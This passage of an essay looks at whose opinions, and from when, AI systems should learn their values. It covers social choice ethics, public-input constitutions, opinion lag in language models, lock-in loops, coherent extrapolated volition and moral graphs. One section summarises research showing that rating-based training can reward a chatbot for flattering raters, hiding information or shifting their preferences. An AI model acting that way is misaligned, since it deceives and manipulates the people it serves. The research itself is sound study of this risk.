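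In *Moral Progress* (2021), Philip Kitcher describes moral progress as solving problems rather than approaching a final truth. When someone complains that a practice harms or excludes them, others have to find out whether the complaint is justified. Kitcher proposes to settle this by asking what would emerge from an ideal conversation in which everyone affected is represented, nobody relies on false beliefs, and all participants look for an outcome the others could live with. Real conversations never meet these conditions, but they can come closer to them.

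These tests work well on the clearest cases. Sterilisation laws relied on bad science, and their supporters didn't listen to the people they wanted to sterilise. White Americans' opposition to interracial marriage faded as Black Americans gained the power to challenge it. The tests are harder to apply to the death penalty. Better evidence about deterrence and wrongful convictions would help, but some people think that murderers deserve to die even if executing them deters nobody. A condemned man's objection doesn't refute that view, because people usually object to being punished, even when they deserve it.

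### Was the change on same-sex marriage an improvement?

Kitcher treats growing acceptance of same-sex love as a leading example of moral progress. Sherif Girgis, Ryan Anderson and Robert George argue in *What Is Marriage?* (2012) that legalising same-sex marriage is a mistake, because marriage is by nature the union of a man and a woman. They say their case depends neither on religion nor on judging homosexuality immoral.

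On their view, marriage is a comprehensive union. It joins two people in body and mind, is naturally suited to having and raising children, and so calls for a permanent and exclusive commitment. They argue that two people unite bodily only if their bodies work together towards a single biological purpose, as the organs of one body do. Reproduction is the only such purpose for which a person needs someone else, and only a man and a woman can pursue it together.

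They contrast this with the idea that marriage is essentially a loving bond between people who share a home. They argue that if this were true, nobody could explain why marriage should involve two people rather than three, why it should be exclusive or last for life, or why the state should take an interest in it when the state doesn't register friendships. They think the state is involved because children do best when their own mother and father stay married. They also argue that the law teaches people what marriage is, so a law that treats it as an emotional bond will make spouses more likely to leave when their feelings change.

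A common objection is that infertile couples can marry. Girgis and his co-authors reply that an infertile husband and wife still unite in the kind of act that leads to reproduction, even though no child results. Critics such as the legal scholar Andrew Koppelman answer that an act that cannot produce a child isn't reproductive in any sense that matters. They think gay couples can have what infertile couples value in their marriages.

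The test of factual error settles part of the dispute. Many Americans once believed that gay people were mentally ill or a danger to children. The American Psychiatric Association stopped classifying homosexuality as a disorder in 1973, and research has not supported the belief about danger. People who came to accept same-sex marriage because they gave up such beliefs changed their minds for a good reason. The prediction that legalisation would weaken marriage can also be tested. In 2024, researchers from the research organisation RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles, reviewed 20 years of studies and found no sign that it had harmed marriage between men and women. Girgis and his co-authors could reply that norms take more than one generation to change, but that reply becomes less convincing as the years pass.

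By Anderson's test, majority opposition to same-sex marriage in 1996 was poor evidence that restricting marriage was right. Straight people supported a restriction that didn't burden them, at a time when many gay people risked losing their jobs and families if they objected openly. But discrediting the poll doesn't refute the conjugal view of marriage, whose defenders never relied on polls.

The test of inclusion can't settle by itself whether legalizing same-sex marriage was progress. Supporters say the old law shut gay couples out of an institution that suits them as well as anyone. Girgis and his co-authors reply that equality means treating like cases alike, so we need to know what marriage is before we can tell whether the law excluded anyone unfairly. The law did exclude gay couples if marriage is a commitment between two adults, but on the conjugal view, marriage requires the bodily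 union of a man and a woman, so gay couples were asking for something else. Calling the change progress because it was inclusive therefore assumes that the conjugal view is wrong.

Kitcher's ideal conversation has the same difficulty. Civil unions were a possible compromise, but many gay couples regarded them as second-class, and some defenders of the conjugal view opposed them as marriage under another name. A philosopher could say that anyone who still refuses to accept same-sex marriage isn't seeking an outcome others can live with, but defenders of the conjugal view could say the same of anyone who insists on it.

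## What does a machine learn from present-day answers?

Suppose a developer had trained a system in 1988 to share Americans' views on marriage. About 12% of Americans then wanted same-sex marriage to be legal, so the system would have learned that it was contrary to human values. A system trained in 2022 would have learned that 71% supported it, and one trained in 2026 that 65% did. The 1988 figure comes from a different survey, but a difference in wording could not explain the gap of nearly 60 points between 1988 and 2022.

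If each system repeated the majority's view, the two later ones would give the same answer. But developers can also train a system to adapt to its user. Republican support for same-sex marriage was 55% in 2022 and 37% in 2026. A system that gave Republicans the answer most of them favour would have endorsed same-sex marriage using the 2022 data and opposed it using the 2026 data, even if the developer had changed nothing else.

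AI systems learn from huge amounts of text, then through preference learning, and sometimes from written rules. They don't usually learn directly from opinion polls, but the material they do learn from also dates from a particular time, so it raises the same problem.

### Who, how and when

*Social choice ethics in artificial intelligence* (Baum, 2020) argues that society has no single moral view for a machine to adopt. A developer who wants a system to follow society's views must therefore decide whose views to include (*standing*), how to identify those views (*measurement*), and how to combine them into one view to guide the system (*aggregation*).

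Each decision can change the result. A system used in America might follow the views of Americans or of everyone its actions affect. Support for same-sex marriage in mid-2026 polls ranged from 51% to 65%, depending on the polling company and the question. Keswani and colleagues found that people often change their answers about hard moral choices within days.

How a system combines people's answers matters even if everyone agrees on the data. Suppose that 40% of people want full marriage rights for gay couples, 25% want civil unions only, and 35% want no legal recognition. A system that picks the most common first choice would endorse marriage. But if the 35% would rather have civil unions than marriage, then 60% prefer civil unions to marriage. If the supporters of marriage would rather have civil unions than nothing, 65% prefer civil unions to no recognition. A system that picks the option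 that beats every other in a two-way vote would then endorse civil unions.

The date of the data is a fourth choice, which developers can easily make without noticing by using whatever data they have. Anyone who prefers the newest data still needs a reason to think that opinion has improved.

### From driverless cars to chatbots

The best-known early attempt to ask people what moral choices machines should make was the Moral Machine, a website that Edmond Awad and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2018. Visitors saw a driverless car whose brakes had failed and chose whom it should kill. People in 233 countries and territories made about 40 million of these choices, and they generally preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

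The strength of these preferences varied between countries, partly in line with their institutions. People from countries with a weaker rule of law were more lenient towards pedestrians who crossed illegally, and people from countries with more economic inequality distinguished more sharply between characters of high and low social status. These are only correlations, but they suggest that a car trained on such choices would learn endogenous preferences, shaped in part by the courts and income distribution of the participants' countries. The participants were also self-selected, and many were young, college-educated men.

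Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues showed in 2018 how a machine could use the data. They used the choices of about 1.3 million participants to estimate how each one would judge a new dilemma, then combined the estimates by voting. The method counts the views of whoever visited the website, and it can't be used to determine whether those people would still agree with their answers a year later.

Language models acquire opinions even when nobody deliberately collects opinions to train them on. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues gave nine models questions from Pew's surveys of Americans. The models' answers differed from the public's about as much as Democrats' answers on climate change differ from Republicans'. Models further trained on human ratings moved towards the views of liberal, well-educated and richer Americans. Durmus and colleagues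 (2023) then gave one model questions from international surveys, and its answers were closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. When they told it to answer as someone from another country would, its answers changed, but sometimes towards a stereotype.

*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of five GPT models whose answers resembled those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. With the later models, naming a country in the prompt brought the answers closer to that country's survey results in 71% to 81% of cases, but the western tilt did not disappear.

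### Asking the public for rules

AI companies have begun to ask selected samples of the public how their systems should behave, instead of leaving it to chance whose views count. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did this with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe recruiting 1,002 American adults, roughly representative by age, sex, income and region. They screened out people who had never read or talked about generative AI.

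Participants proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals. They contributed 1,127 statements, which the researchers reduced to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and rules that training could not put into effect. To choose among these, the researchers first used the voting patterns to sort participants into two groups with different opinions. They then scored each statement by

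share of group A who agree × share of group B who agree

For example, suppose group A has twice as many members as group B. If 98% of group A and 70% of group B support a statement, then 89% of everyone supports it, and it scores 0.98 × 0.70 = 0.69. If 86% of each group supports another statement, it scores 0.86 × 0.86 = 0.74. The second statement is less popular overall but scores higher because neither group objects much.

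The cut-off was 0.723, so only the second would have gone into the constitution, Anthropic's term for its written rules for a model. The researchers chose that cut-off so that the public's constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own, and it had no moral significance.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The scoring protects a minority only if it is large and distinctive enough for the software to identify it as a group. If 3% of participants used wheelchairs and their views on most statements were typical, their objection to one statement would hardly affect its score.

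Anthropic (2023) published 75 principles drawn from public input. Huang and colleagues trained one model on them and another on the company's standard constitution. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias on a standard test and did equally well at language and mathematics. On contentious topics, it was more likely to reframe the question positively than to refuse to answer. This shows that a developer can use public input without making a model less capable, but it doesn't show that the public's principles are better.

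The research had a small effect on Anthropic's products. The company added one principle from it, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its Claude 3 models. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a later and much longer text, lists Anthropic staff and several Claude models among the contributors and thanks external reviewers.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, asked people about examples instead of rules. Its *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a study of about 1,000 English readers in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Each participant saw five to 20 requests on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same answers according to the company's rulebook, the Model Spec.

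People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure may overstate public agreement with the written rules, because the model that applied them had learned from data on human preferences.

OpenAI used the disagreements to draft changes to the rulebook, then adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. According to LLMBase, an AI news site, OpenAI did not adopt participants' wishes on tailored political content and adult erotica. Its reviewers considered risks that participants had not been asked to weigh, such as large-scale political manipulation. That may be a good reason to overrule the participants, but it means the company decided which preferences had been considered carefully enough. OpenAI also didn't show participants the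 final proposals, so they had no chance to say whether it had understood them.

Both exercises asked about chatbot behaviour, which many people had probably thought little about before. Anthropic has since surveyed 51,993 Americans about their attitudes to AI, in November and December 2025, and it plans to repeat the survey regularly. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is still investing in collecting public views. Companies are consulting the public more, but they still write the rules and decide how far to follow the answers.

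### Models that lag behind opinion

A model learns about public opinion largely from text and ratings of earlier years, whereas a company can survey the public this month. In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025), Liu, Kaneko and Chu compared answers from GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 with successive rounds of the World Values Survey, which has asked people in many countries about their values since the 1980s. Both models' answers matched the latest round best. The researchers assumed that models should reflect contemporary opinion, and they suggest that models do so partly because present-day people rate their answers.

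Newer studies find that models' answers match the latest surveys less closely for individual countries. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, tested four recent models on 40 countries. They placed each country on a map with two axes, one from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with security to concern with self-expression. When the prompt named a country but no year, the models put it fairly close to its latest surveyed position. Averaged over all countries, the latest survey fitted best, as Liu and his colleagues had found. But for individual countries, the latest survey was the best match in only 36% of cases with Claude Opus 4.8 and about 57% with the two best models. On average, the models' answers best fitted a survey between 4.5 and seven years older than the latest one.

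The models also understated change. In ten countries that had moved steadily in one direction, the typical model movement was between 45% and 68% of the real movement. Six countries had reversed direction, and the four models reproduced the reversal in four of the 24 combinations of model and country.

Saha, Khurana and colleagues (2026), in *ChronoCulture*, looked at single questions rather than positions on a map. They collected 10,360 cases in which people in one country had answered the same question in two different years, and asked six models to predict the percentages for each year. To measure change, they calculated how far opinion had moved along the scale of possible answers. In Bangladesh, for instance, the share of people who called army rule "very bad" fell from 70.1% in 1996 to 38.9% in 2018. Many moved to "fairly bad", "fairly good" or "very good". At the three boundaries between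 the four answers, the share on the more favourable side rose by 12.1, 32.2 and 31.3 points, so the change is

(0.121 + 0.322 + 0.313) / 3 = 0.25

or a quarter of the scale. "Very bad" was still the most common answer in 2018. A system that learned only the most common answer would have missed the change, and the same is true in 68% of the cases where opinion moved noticeably.

In more than 80% of those cases, a model's predictions for two different years were both closer to the same year's results. Naming a year improved some predictions and made about as many worse, but it did help with older years when opinion had changed a lot. The models did worst on politics. They predicted both years accurately in 71% of cases where views of democracy had stayed stable, but in only 17% where those views had changed a lot.

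These studies test whether a model can describe a population's views, not whether it shares them. A historian can accurately report what Americans thought in 1958 while disagreeing with it, and a chatbot could do the same. But a developer who relies on a model to represent the public, for example by simulating survey respondents, would get outdated opinions without knowing it. The surveys in these tests also end in 2022 or 2023, so they can't show whether models reflect the recent fall in American support for same-sex marriage. The models mostly missed earlier reversals, which is some reason to doubt that they do.

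### A system that changes what people want

Monthly surveys would remove much of this lag, but they would not help if the system were changing the answers. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem mathematically, building on the Markov decision process, a standard model of sequential decisions. At each step the world is in some state, the system chooses an action, and the action affects which state comes next. A fixed reward function scores each step, and the system looks for the way of acting with the highest expected total score.

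Carroll and colleagues add the person to the state, using θ for everything in the person's mind that affects how they judge what happens, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's action can now change θ as well as the world, and each θ has its own reward function. The same action can therefore get a high score from a person today and a low one from the same person next week. To calculate a total, the developer has to choose which θ's reward function to use at each step.

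Suppose a news app chooses between a calm feed and an angry one on each of two days. Its user, Tom, prefers calm news at first and would rate a calm feed 5 and an angry one 2. But a day of angry news changes his tastes, and from then on he rates an angry feed 10 and a calm one 1. The table compares two plans.

| Plan for the two days | By Tom's tastes on each day | By his original tastes | By his final tastes |
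|---|---|---|---|
| Calm, then calm | 5 + 5 = 10 | 5 + 5 = 10 | 5 + 5 = 10 |
| Angry, then angry | 2 + 10 = 12 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 10 + 10 = 20 |

Mixing the two feeds never gives the best score. An app that maximises Tom's ratings as he gives them will show him angry news on both days, for a total of 12 instead of 10. This lowers his rating on the first day but raises it by more on the second. It can happen without anyone intending it, if the app learns by trial and error that users shown angry news early give higher ratings later.

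The best plan can also depend on whether plans are judged by present or future tastes. If Tom at first rated angry news −6, the angry plan would score −6 + 10 = 4 when each day's news is judged by his tastes that day, and the app would keep to calm news. Judged by his final tastes, the angry plan would still score 20, because he would then rate the angry news on both days at 10.

Carroll and colleagues argue that existing training methods resemble these ways of scoring. A recommendation system that learns to maximise clicks over time uses people's tastes at the time of each click. A chatbot trained on human ratings is closer to using final tastes, since raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have influenced them. This training can therefore reward the chatbot for flattering raters or hiding information from them.

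Using only original tastes would protect Tom, but it fails in other cases. If he had started using the app after he became fond of angry news, it would keep him that way, even if he later began to lose interest. Following original preferences can also lead someone into a life that doesn't suit them. In an example that the researchers adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that followed his original wish would push him into poetry and keep him there even though he was miserable.

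The researchers compare eight ways of scoring and find fault with all of them. One uses the preferences a person would have developed without the system. This allows for natural changes of mind, but prevents the system from helping people improve on those preferences. The most cautious method lets the system act only if every version of the person would prefer the result to having no system. Under this rule, Tom's app could never show angry news, because the original Tom objects. But a tutor or a therapist could often do nothing either, since their work is to change people who may not yet want to change.

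The mathematics can't show which changes are good. Suppose the app plays music, and the table has "jazz" in place of "angry news". Tom finds jazz dull on the first day and loves it on the second. The numbers are the same, but most people would think the app had done him a favour. To tell the two cases apart, we need a view about which influences are legitimate, much as we need one to judge an institution that teaches people to approve of it.

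### How much weight should earlier and later selves have?

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew asks how people should make decisions that will change what they value. He treats a person's past, present and future selves like members of a group who disagree, and argues for taking a weighted average of their preferences. He leaves people considerable freedom in choosing the weights.

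Let w be the weight of the original Tom and 1 − w the weight of the Tom who likes angry news. The original Tom gives the calm plan 10 and the angry plan 4. The later Tom would give the calm plan 1 + 1 = 2 and the angry plan 20. The weighted scores are

calm plan: 10w + 2(1 − w)

angry plan: 4w + 20(1 − w)

They are equal when w is 0.75, so the app should keep to calm news only if the original Tom has more than three-quarters of the weight. The threshold is that high partly because the later Tom gives more extreme ratings. If we halved his ratings, on the grounds that he exaggerates, it would fall to 60%. So the weights can't tell us what the app should do unless we know how to compare the two scales, which is as difficult as comparing Chinese and Mexican answers about political influence.

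It is also odd to give the later Tom any weight in deciding whether to create him. A person who takes up the piano also creates a self with new tastes, but she chooses to do so, for reasons she can examine. Tom didn't choose to like angry news. We could give no weight to a self produced by someone else's manipulation, but we would then need a way to decide what counts as manipulation, which the weighted average doesn't provide.

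The system could also take a weighted average across the three years at the start of this section. With equal weights, support for same-sex marriage would be (12 + 71 + 65) / 3, or about 49%, and the system's answer would be narrowly against it. Pettigrew's reasons for respecting earlier selves don't carry over easily to this case. Someone who spent years training as a doctor may owe something to the younger self who made the sacrifice. But many of the Americans of 1988 have died, and those who changed their minds after getting to know gay people would not want their old opinion to count.

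### Learning from opinions the system has shaped

A chatbot that talks to millions of people can affect the opinions its successors will train on. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu et al., 2025) describes a loop in which models learn people's beliefs, repeat them to users, and then learn them again in a stronger form. The paper suggests that this could reduce the variety of opinion and eventually entrench a false belief.

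The loop can occur even if the model is unbiased. Suppose people rate a policy from 0 to 100, and a chatbot always gives the current average. Each year everyone moves a tenth of the way towards the chatbot's view, and the developer retrains it on the new answers. The average never changes, but each person's distance from it shrinks by a tenth a year. After ten years the distance is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of what it was. A pollster would find a growing consensus, although nobody had learned anything about the policy. If the average was mistaken at the start, it would stay just as mistaken, but people would disagree with it less.

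Such a consensus is poor moral evidence because everyone in this example has consulted the same source. A consensus that comes from a shared upbringing is weak for the same reason. Daryani and colleagues found that a chatbot lagged several years behind opinion, and such a chatbot would also pull the average back towards an earlier view.

Qiu and colleagues support their hypothesis with a formal model, simulations and real ChatGPT conversations. In the conversations, the variety of ideas in users' messages dropped after new versions of the underlying model came out, and stayed lower. They call this the first real-world evidence of such a loop.

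This evidence is suggestive at best. The variety of what people type to a chatbot is only a rough guide to the variety of their beliefs, and people asking for help with code may reveal very little about their values. A new version can also attract different users or encourage different tasks. Even if conversations did make users' beliefs more alike, researchers would still need to show that the next model learned from the change to establish the loop. The example above also leaves out everything that creates disagreement, such as new events, rival chatbots and arguments with relatives. Qiu and colleagues accept that they don't know how these forces would interact with the loop.

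Some people may deliberately try to change public opinion. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's summary of a later paper by Baum, warns that anyone who wants to control a system built on society's values could try to change those values, or even who belongs to society. Opponents of California's billionaire tax spent heavily to influence one vote. If a widely used AI system followed public opinion on thousands of questions, campaigners would have much more to gain by changing that opinion.

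### The case for present-day answers

Outsiders can check present-day answers. Saha and Daryani and their colleagues used polls from each year to show that models lag behind opinion. One proposed alternative is for a system to follow what people would want after ideal reflection, but no survey could disprove a company's claim that its system did so.

The public's answers also restrain developers. When developers decide how a chatbot should talk about abortion, their own views are likely to prevail unless they have evidence of what other people think. OpenAI published its participants' answers, so critics can see where the company departed from them and ask it to explain. The restraint is limited because the company chose the prompts, the participants and the model that interpreted its rules, but the company is still easier to hold to account than a developer that never asked the public.

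This defence doesn't require the majority to be right. A supporter of Waldron's view of democracy could say that a company has no more authority than anyone else to settle moral disputes for its users, and that asking them at least shows them respect. She would still want a fairer procedure than a survey.

Developers can also repeat the survey and retrain the system, so a mistake in the 1988 data need not last. A large general sample such as Anthropic's includes people who never use chatbots. If regular users' views became more alike over the years while non-users' did not, that would be a warning that the systems were shaping opinion, though the two groups differ in other ways.

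Asking people again corrects a system's mistakes only while they remain able to disagree with it. Carroll and colleagues point out that someone whose preferences a system has changed may simply confirm the new ones when asked again. Tom, for example, would tell next year's interviewer that he likes angry news. Developers would therefore have to keep the old answers and find out what happened between the two interviews before treating the new answers as a correction.

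## What could a machine use besides present-day opinion?

A system that shared most Americans' views in 1937 would have favoured compulsory sterilisation, and one that shared them in 1958 would have disapproved of marriage between Black and white people. Newer surveys would not have helped, because up-to-date surveys recorded those views. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed other things for a machine to follow, such as what people would want if they knew more, or the reasons behind their answers. Four questions help to compare the proposals:

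- Could the method have departed from the majority of an earlier era for good reasons? A coin toss would have departed from it half the time, so the reasons matter.
- Does it avoid favouring the institutions that people happen to live under?
- Who could manipulate it?
- Can people correct its mistakes later?

Sterilisation and interracial marriage are convenient test cases because few people now defend what the majority once thought about them. But since we already accept the answers, it is easy to imagine that a method would have reached them. A method that seems to pass these tests may still fail on questions that today's majority gets wrong.

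### What people would want if they knew more

In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, the economist John Harsanyi distinguishes people's actual preferences from the informed preferences they would have if they knew all the relevant facts and made full use of them. Suppose Ron has pneumonia and asks for medicine B, wrongly believing it works better than A. His actual preference is for B, but his informed preference is for A. Harsanyi thinks economists and moral philosophers should judge people's interests by their informed preferences.

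He also requires the preference to be genuine, which rules out a compulsion, such as washing one's hands all day for no reason, and a taste someone has talked himself into because it is fashionable. Otherwise he leaves the verdict to the person concerned. Most dying patients would presumably choose strong painkillers after careful thought, but Freud refused them because he wanted to think clearly.

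The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a similar test, which he called cognitive psychotherapy. As Velleman (1988) explains in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, a person repeatedly and vividly pictures every fact that might affect a desire, without being told what is good, and the desire is rational if it remains. The facts include those that the science of the day accepts and those that publicly available evidence supports.

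This treatment might have changed the mind of an American who favoured sterilisation in 1937, after neurologists had rejected the science behind the policy. Twenty years earlier, when eugenics had more scientific support, the same treatment might have strengthened his support for sterilisation.

Giving people more information also does little to counter the influence of institutions. Norwegians and Americans who divided six dollars between two workers had the same facts and still disagreed. An East German can fully understand private pensions and still want the state to provide hers.

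Harsanyi concedes that nobody can observe informed preferences directly. A doctor can explain the medicines to Ron and ask him again, but for most moral questions somebody has to decide which facts are relevant and predict what people would think if they absorbed all of those facts. Even complete information may not be enough, because people can irrationally neglect their own future welfare. *Utility, informed preference, or happiness* makes this point and argues that Harsanyi's reasons for correcting ignorance, followed through, imply that happiness is what ultimately matters. A developer who followed that argument would be applying a theory of what is good for people, rather than only following their preferences.

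### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky extended the idea of informed preferences to all of humanity. He was planning for a hypothetical machine far more intelligent than people and able to model their minds in detail.

His simplest example resembles Ron's. Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so what Yudkowsky calls Fred's *volition* is to get box B. In a harder case, Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others. In fact he hates Steve, but he also believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become a man who hates nobody. That man would be horrified by the plan, so the machine would leave the killing out of Fred's volition.

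For humanity as a whole, the procedure would run roughly as follows:

1. The machine predicts what each person would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the person they wish to be, and had developed further in the company of others.
2. It estimates how far to trust each prediction. It trusts a prediction less if the person could develop in several directions, if their wishes contradict each other, or if the result would be very hard to explain to the person as they are now.
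3. It looks for wishes on which people's predicted selves strongly agree.
4. It acts on those wishes and leaves other matters open. It needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about.
5. It lets the result rewrite the procedure, replace it with something else, or shut it down.

Yudkowsky was still revising these rules as he wrote. He came to doubt that the requirement for agreement should apply from the start, because it might make a flawed procedure too hard to replace.

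Agreement depends on how strong and consistent people's wishes are, as well as how many people share them. Yudkowsky says that a mild, confused preference among 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one among 10%. He gives no formula, but suppose the machine multiplied the number of people by the strength of their wishes. In 1988, 71% of Americans opposed same-sex marriage and about 12% supported it, so the supporters would have prevailed if their wishes had been more than about six times as strong as the opponents'. They could also have prevailed if the machine had predicted that better information would remove much of the opposition.

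The procedure is meant to move beyond the moral views of its own era. Yudkowsky recalls segregated buses and asks which ordinary practices of today will look as bad to people who have thought further. If the procedure worked, it would be better than informed preferences at departing from a mistaken majority, because it would also correct for prejudices that people wish they didn't have.

Confirming that the procedure worked seems much harder. Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. He imagines Americans of 1800 looking at the America of 2000, and thinks even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. A judge from 1800 might therefore have vetoed the change that the procedure was supposed to discover. But without a judge, people could not tell moral growth from a malfunction. Yudkowsky leaves open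 whether the machine would need one.

His advice is more cautious for dealings between people. A helpful friend should not act on a prediction about Fred that Fred would reject, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's true wishes while Fred protests. It seems reasonable to be just as suspicious of a company that says its chatbot follows humanity's extrapolated volition.

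### Different routes of reflection

Even a perfect prediction of what someone would want after reflection might not produce one answer. Suppose Anna believes that nobody deserves a reward for luck, and also that the more talented of two workers deserves more pay. If she starts by thinking hard about the principle, she may drop her judgment about the workers and favour higher taxes on the talented. If she starts with dozens of particular cases, she may drop the principle and accept more inequality. Either way, she ends up informed, consistent and content with her conclusions. A machine predicting what she would want has to choose a route for her, average the two outcomes, or treat the question as unsettled.

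Yudkowsky's procedure would treat a question that still divides people after reflection as unsettled and wait for them to decide. That is prudent, but if reflection leaves most current disagreements unresolved, the machine would give little guidance on the questions where developers most want it.

The machine's starting instructions could also affect its final conclusions. Yudkowsky accepts that several reasonable definitions of volition might each lead to a different final version, and that each might be best by its own standard. He says he would be satisfied with any that made the world a nice place to live. But somebody would still have to judge what is nice, and he did not want programmers to have more say in that than anyone else. His later essay *What I Think, If Not Why* proposes combining the possible reflective equilibria of the whole species and acting on whatever has the most support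 among them. To do this, a machine would also need to answer the moral question of how much weight each route to an equilibrium deserves.

Recent writers have mostly stopped looking for a single endpoint. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) questions whether people would converge and whether the idea of convergence is useful. *Positive Alignment* (2026) sets more immediate goals for helping people flourish, and predicts that many developers and users will keep pursuing different ends.

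*Position* (2026) keeps the idea of a better standard than present behaviour but sets a minimum that no prediction about human wishes can override. It consists of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, on the grounds that people need these for almost any goal. Developers can already test a system's accuracy against the world, but they can't test an extrapolation of human wishes. The minimum also rules out kindly lies, even if an idealised humanity would approve of them. An honest system in 1937 would have told people that the science did not support sterilisation. But honesty alone would not have settled whether a system in 1958 should favour interracial marriage, because the majority's mistake was not mainly factual.

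### Asking people after they have talked

Researchers can find out what people would think after a discussion by holding one and asking them. The political scientist James Fishkin designed *deliberative polls* for this purpose. A pollster questions a random sample of people, gives them briefing papers that present both sides, and brings them together, often for a weekend. The participants talk in small groups with moderators, question experts who disagree with each other, and then answer the original questions again.

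A second random group answers the same questions before and after the weekend but doesn't attend. Suppose that support for a tax rises from 40% to 55% among those who attend, and from 40% to 44% among those who don't. News or chance may have caused four points of the rise, so the best estimate of the weekend's effect is 11 points.

*America in One Room*, a 2019 deliberative poll, used a national sample of registered voters and a control group. Its organisers reported that Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on many of the most divisive proposals. People may move closer because they have learned something, or because it is unpleasant to keep disagreeing with someone face to face. Interviewing participants again months later, away from the group, would help to distinguish between these explanations.

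The organisers have a lot of influence. A moderator can let a confident speaker dominate, and whoever writes the briefing papers decides which facts everyone will discuss. Stantcheva's tax videos showed that the choice of facts can matter even if every sentence is accurate. Pollsters could measure this effect by commissioning two fair briefings and assigning them to groups at random. If support was 60% after one and 45% after the other, nobody could call either figure the public's considered judgment.

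A deliberative poll in 1937 could have presented the neurologists' evidence to people who had never heard it. One in 1958 would have required white participants to discuss interracial marriage with Black participants, which an ordinary poll did not. The Florida canvassing experiment suggests that such conversations can reduce prejudice. But white participants would have been a large majority in almost every group, and all of them had grown up under the institutions they were discussing. Hearing new arguments for a weekend might not undo the effects of that upbringing.

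The method would also be slow. Participants can discuss only a few subjects in a weekend, but users ask chatbots new moral questions every day. Developers would need a way to infer answers to all the other questions from the participants' conclusions on a few.

### Which value is wiser?

One way to generalise from a few questions is to collect people's reasons as well as their conclusions. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) defines a value as a standard that someone uses in choosing and cares about for its own sake. For example, a woman picking a restaurant for dinner with an old friend needs one that is open, but she values one where they can talk intimately.

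They tested the idea on 500 Americans, who represented the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions that someone might ask a chatbot: a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old behave, or a user asks what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used. A program based on GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about what the chatbot should consider in its reply. If someone began with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", the program asked about choices they had made and what they had paid attention to when making them. It summed up the answer on a card, which the participant could edit. 97% of participants arrived at a card.

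Next, the program wrote short stories in which a person moves from one participant's value to another's. Participants said whether the person had become wiser. The researchers define value D as wiser than value A if someone who learns to choose by D no longer needs A, because D clarifies what mattered about A or balances it against other concerns. If most participants said the person had become wiser, the researchers drew an arrow from A to D. They call the resulting network a *moral graph*.

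They ranked the values with PageRank, a method that Google developed for ranking web pages. It gives more credit for beating a value that has itself beaten others. In a simplified version, each value starts with one point and passes 85% of its total to the value that people judge wiser. Suppose that people judge A wiser than B and C, and D wiser than A:

B = 1 and C = 1

A = 1 + 0.85 × (1 + 1) = 2.7

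D = 1 + 0.85 × 2.7 = 3.3

D ranks first although it won only one comparison and A won two. The researchers compare this to filling a job by asking everyone for the best person they know, then asking those people the same question.

The trial produced 85 distinct values and 100 arrows, and the judgments formed only one small loop. The typical participant took 15 minutes. Afterwards, 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% thought their own value's final position was fair, although many had seen other values rank above it.

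In 60 conversations, a participant said she had had an abortion or considered one. The value that came up most often in them, "informed autonomy", rose to the top of the method's ranking as more people took part, but slipped slightly in a simple vote count. If this happened regularly, the method could give weight to the people who know most about a situation without anyone choosing the experts beforehand. So far the evidence is one value on one question, and that value came up in only about 13 of the 60 conversations (22%).

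A moral graph could have departed from majority opinion in 1958 if white participants had read what a Black husband cared about in his marriage and recognised it as wiser than what they had said themselves. An arrow from one value to a wiser one still needs majority agreement, so the method depends on people being better at recognising wisdom than at producing it. That is plausible for advice to a frightened girl, but less so where the majority would lose power by agreeing.

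The question participants answered was also easier than the one that divides Americans, which is whether abortion should be legal. People who disagree about that can agree that a chatbot ought to help a girl think clearly and talk to someone she trusts. Klingefjord and colleagues accept that in some conflicts no value balances both sides, and they suggest separate models or an ordinary vote for those.

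The process is most obviously open to manipulation through GPT-4's stories, which the researchers designed to make each change look like a gain in wisdom. They acknowledge that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. It would be useful to test whether participants reject an equally persuasive story in the opposite direction. The researchers found that well-meaning participants who repeated slogans felt as well represented as anyone else, but they did not test organised groups trying to distort the result. They also did not train a model on the graph, so they can't show that one would behave better.

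### Norms for a particular role

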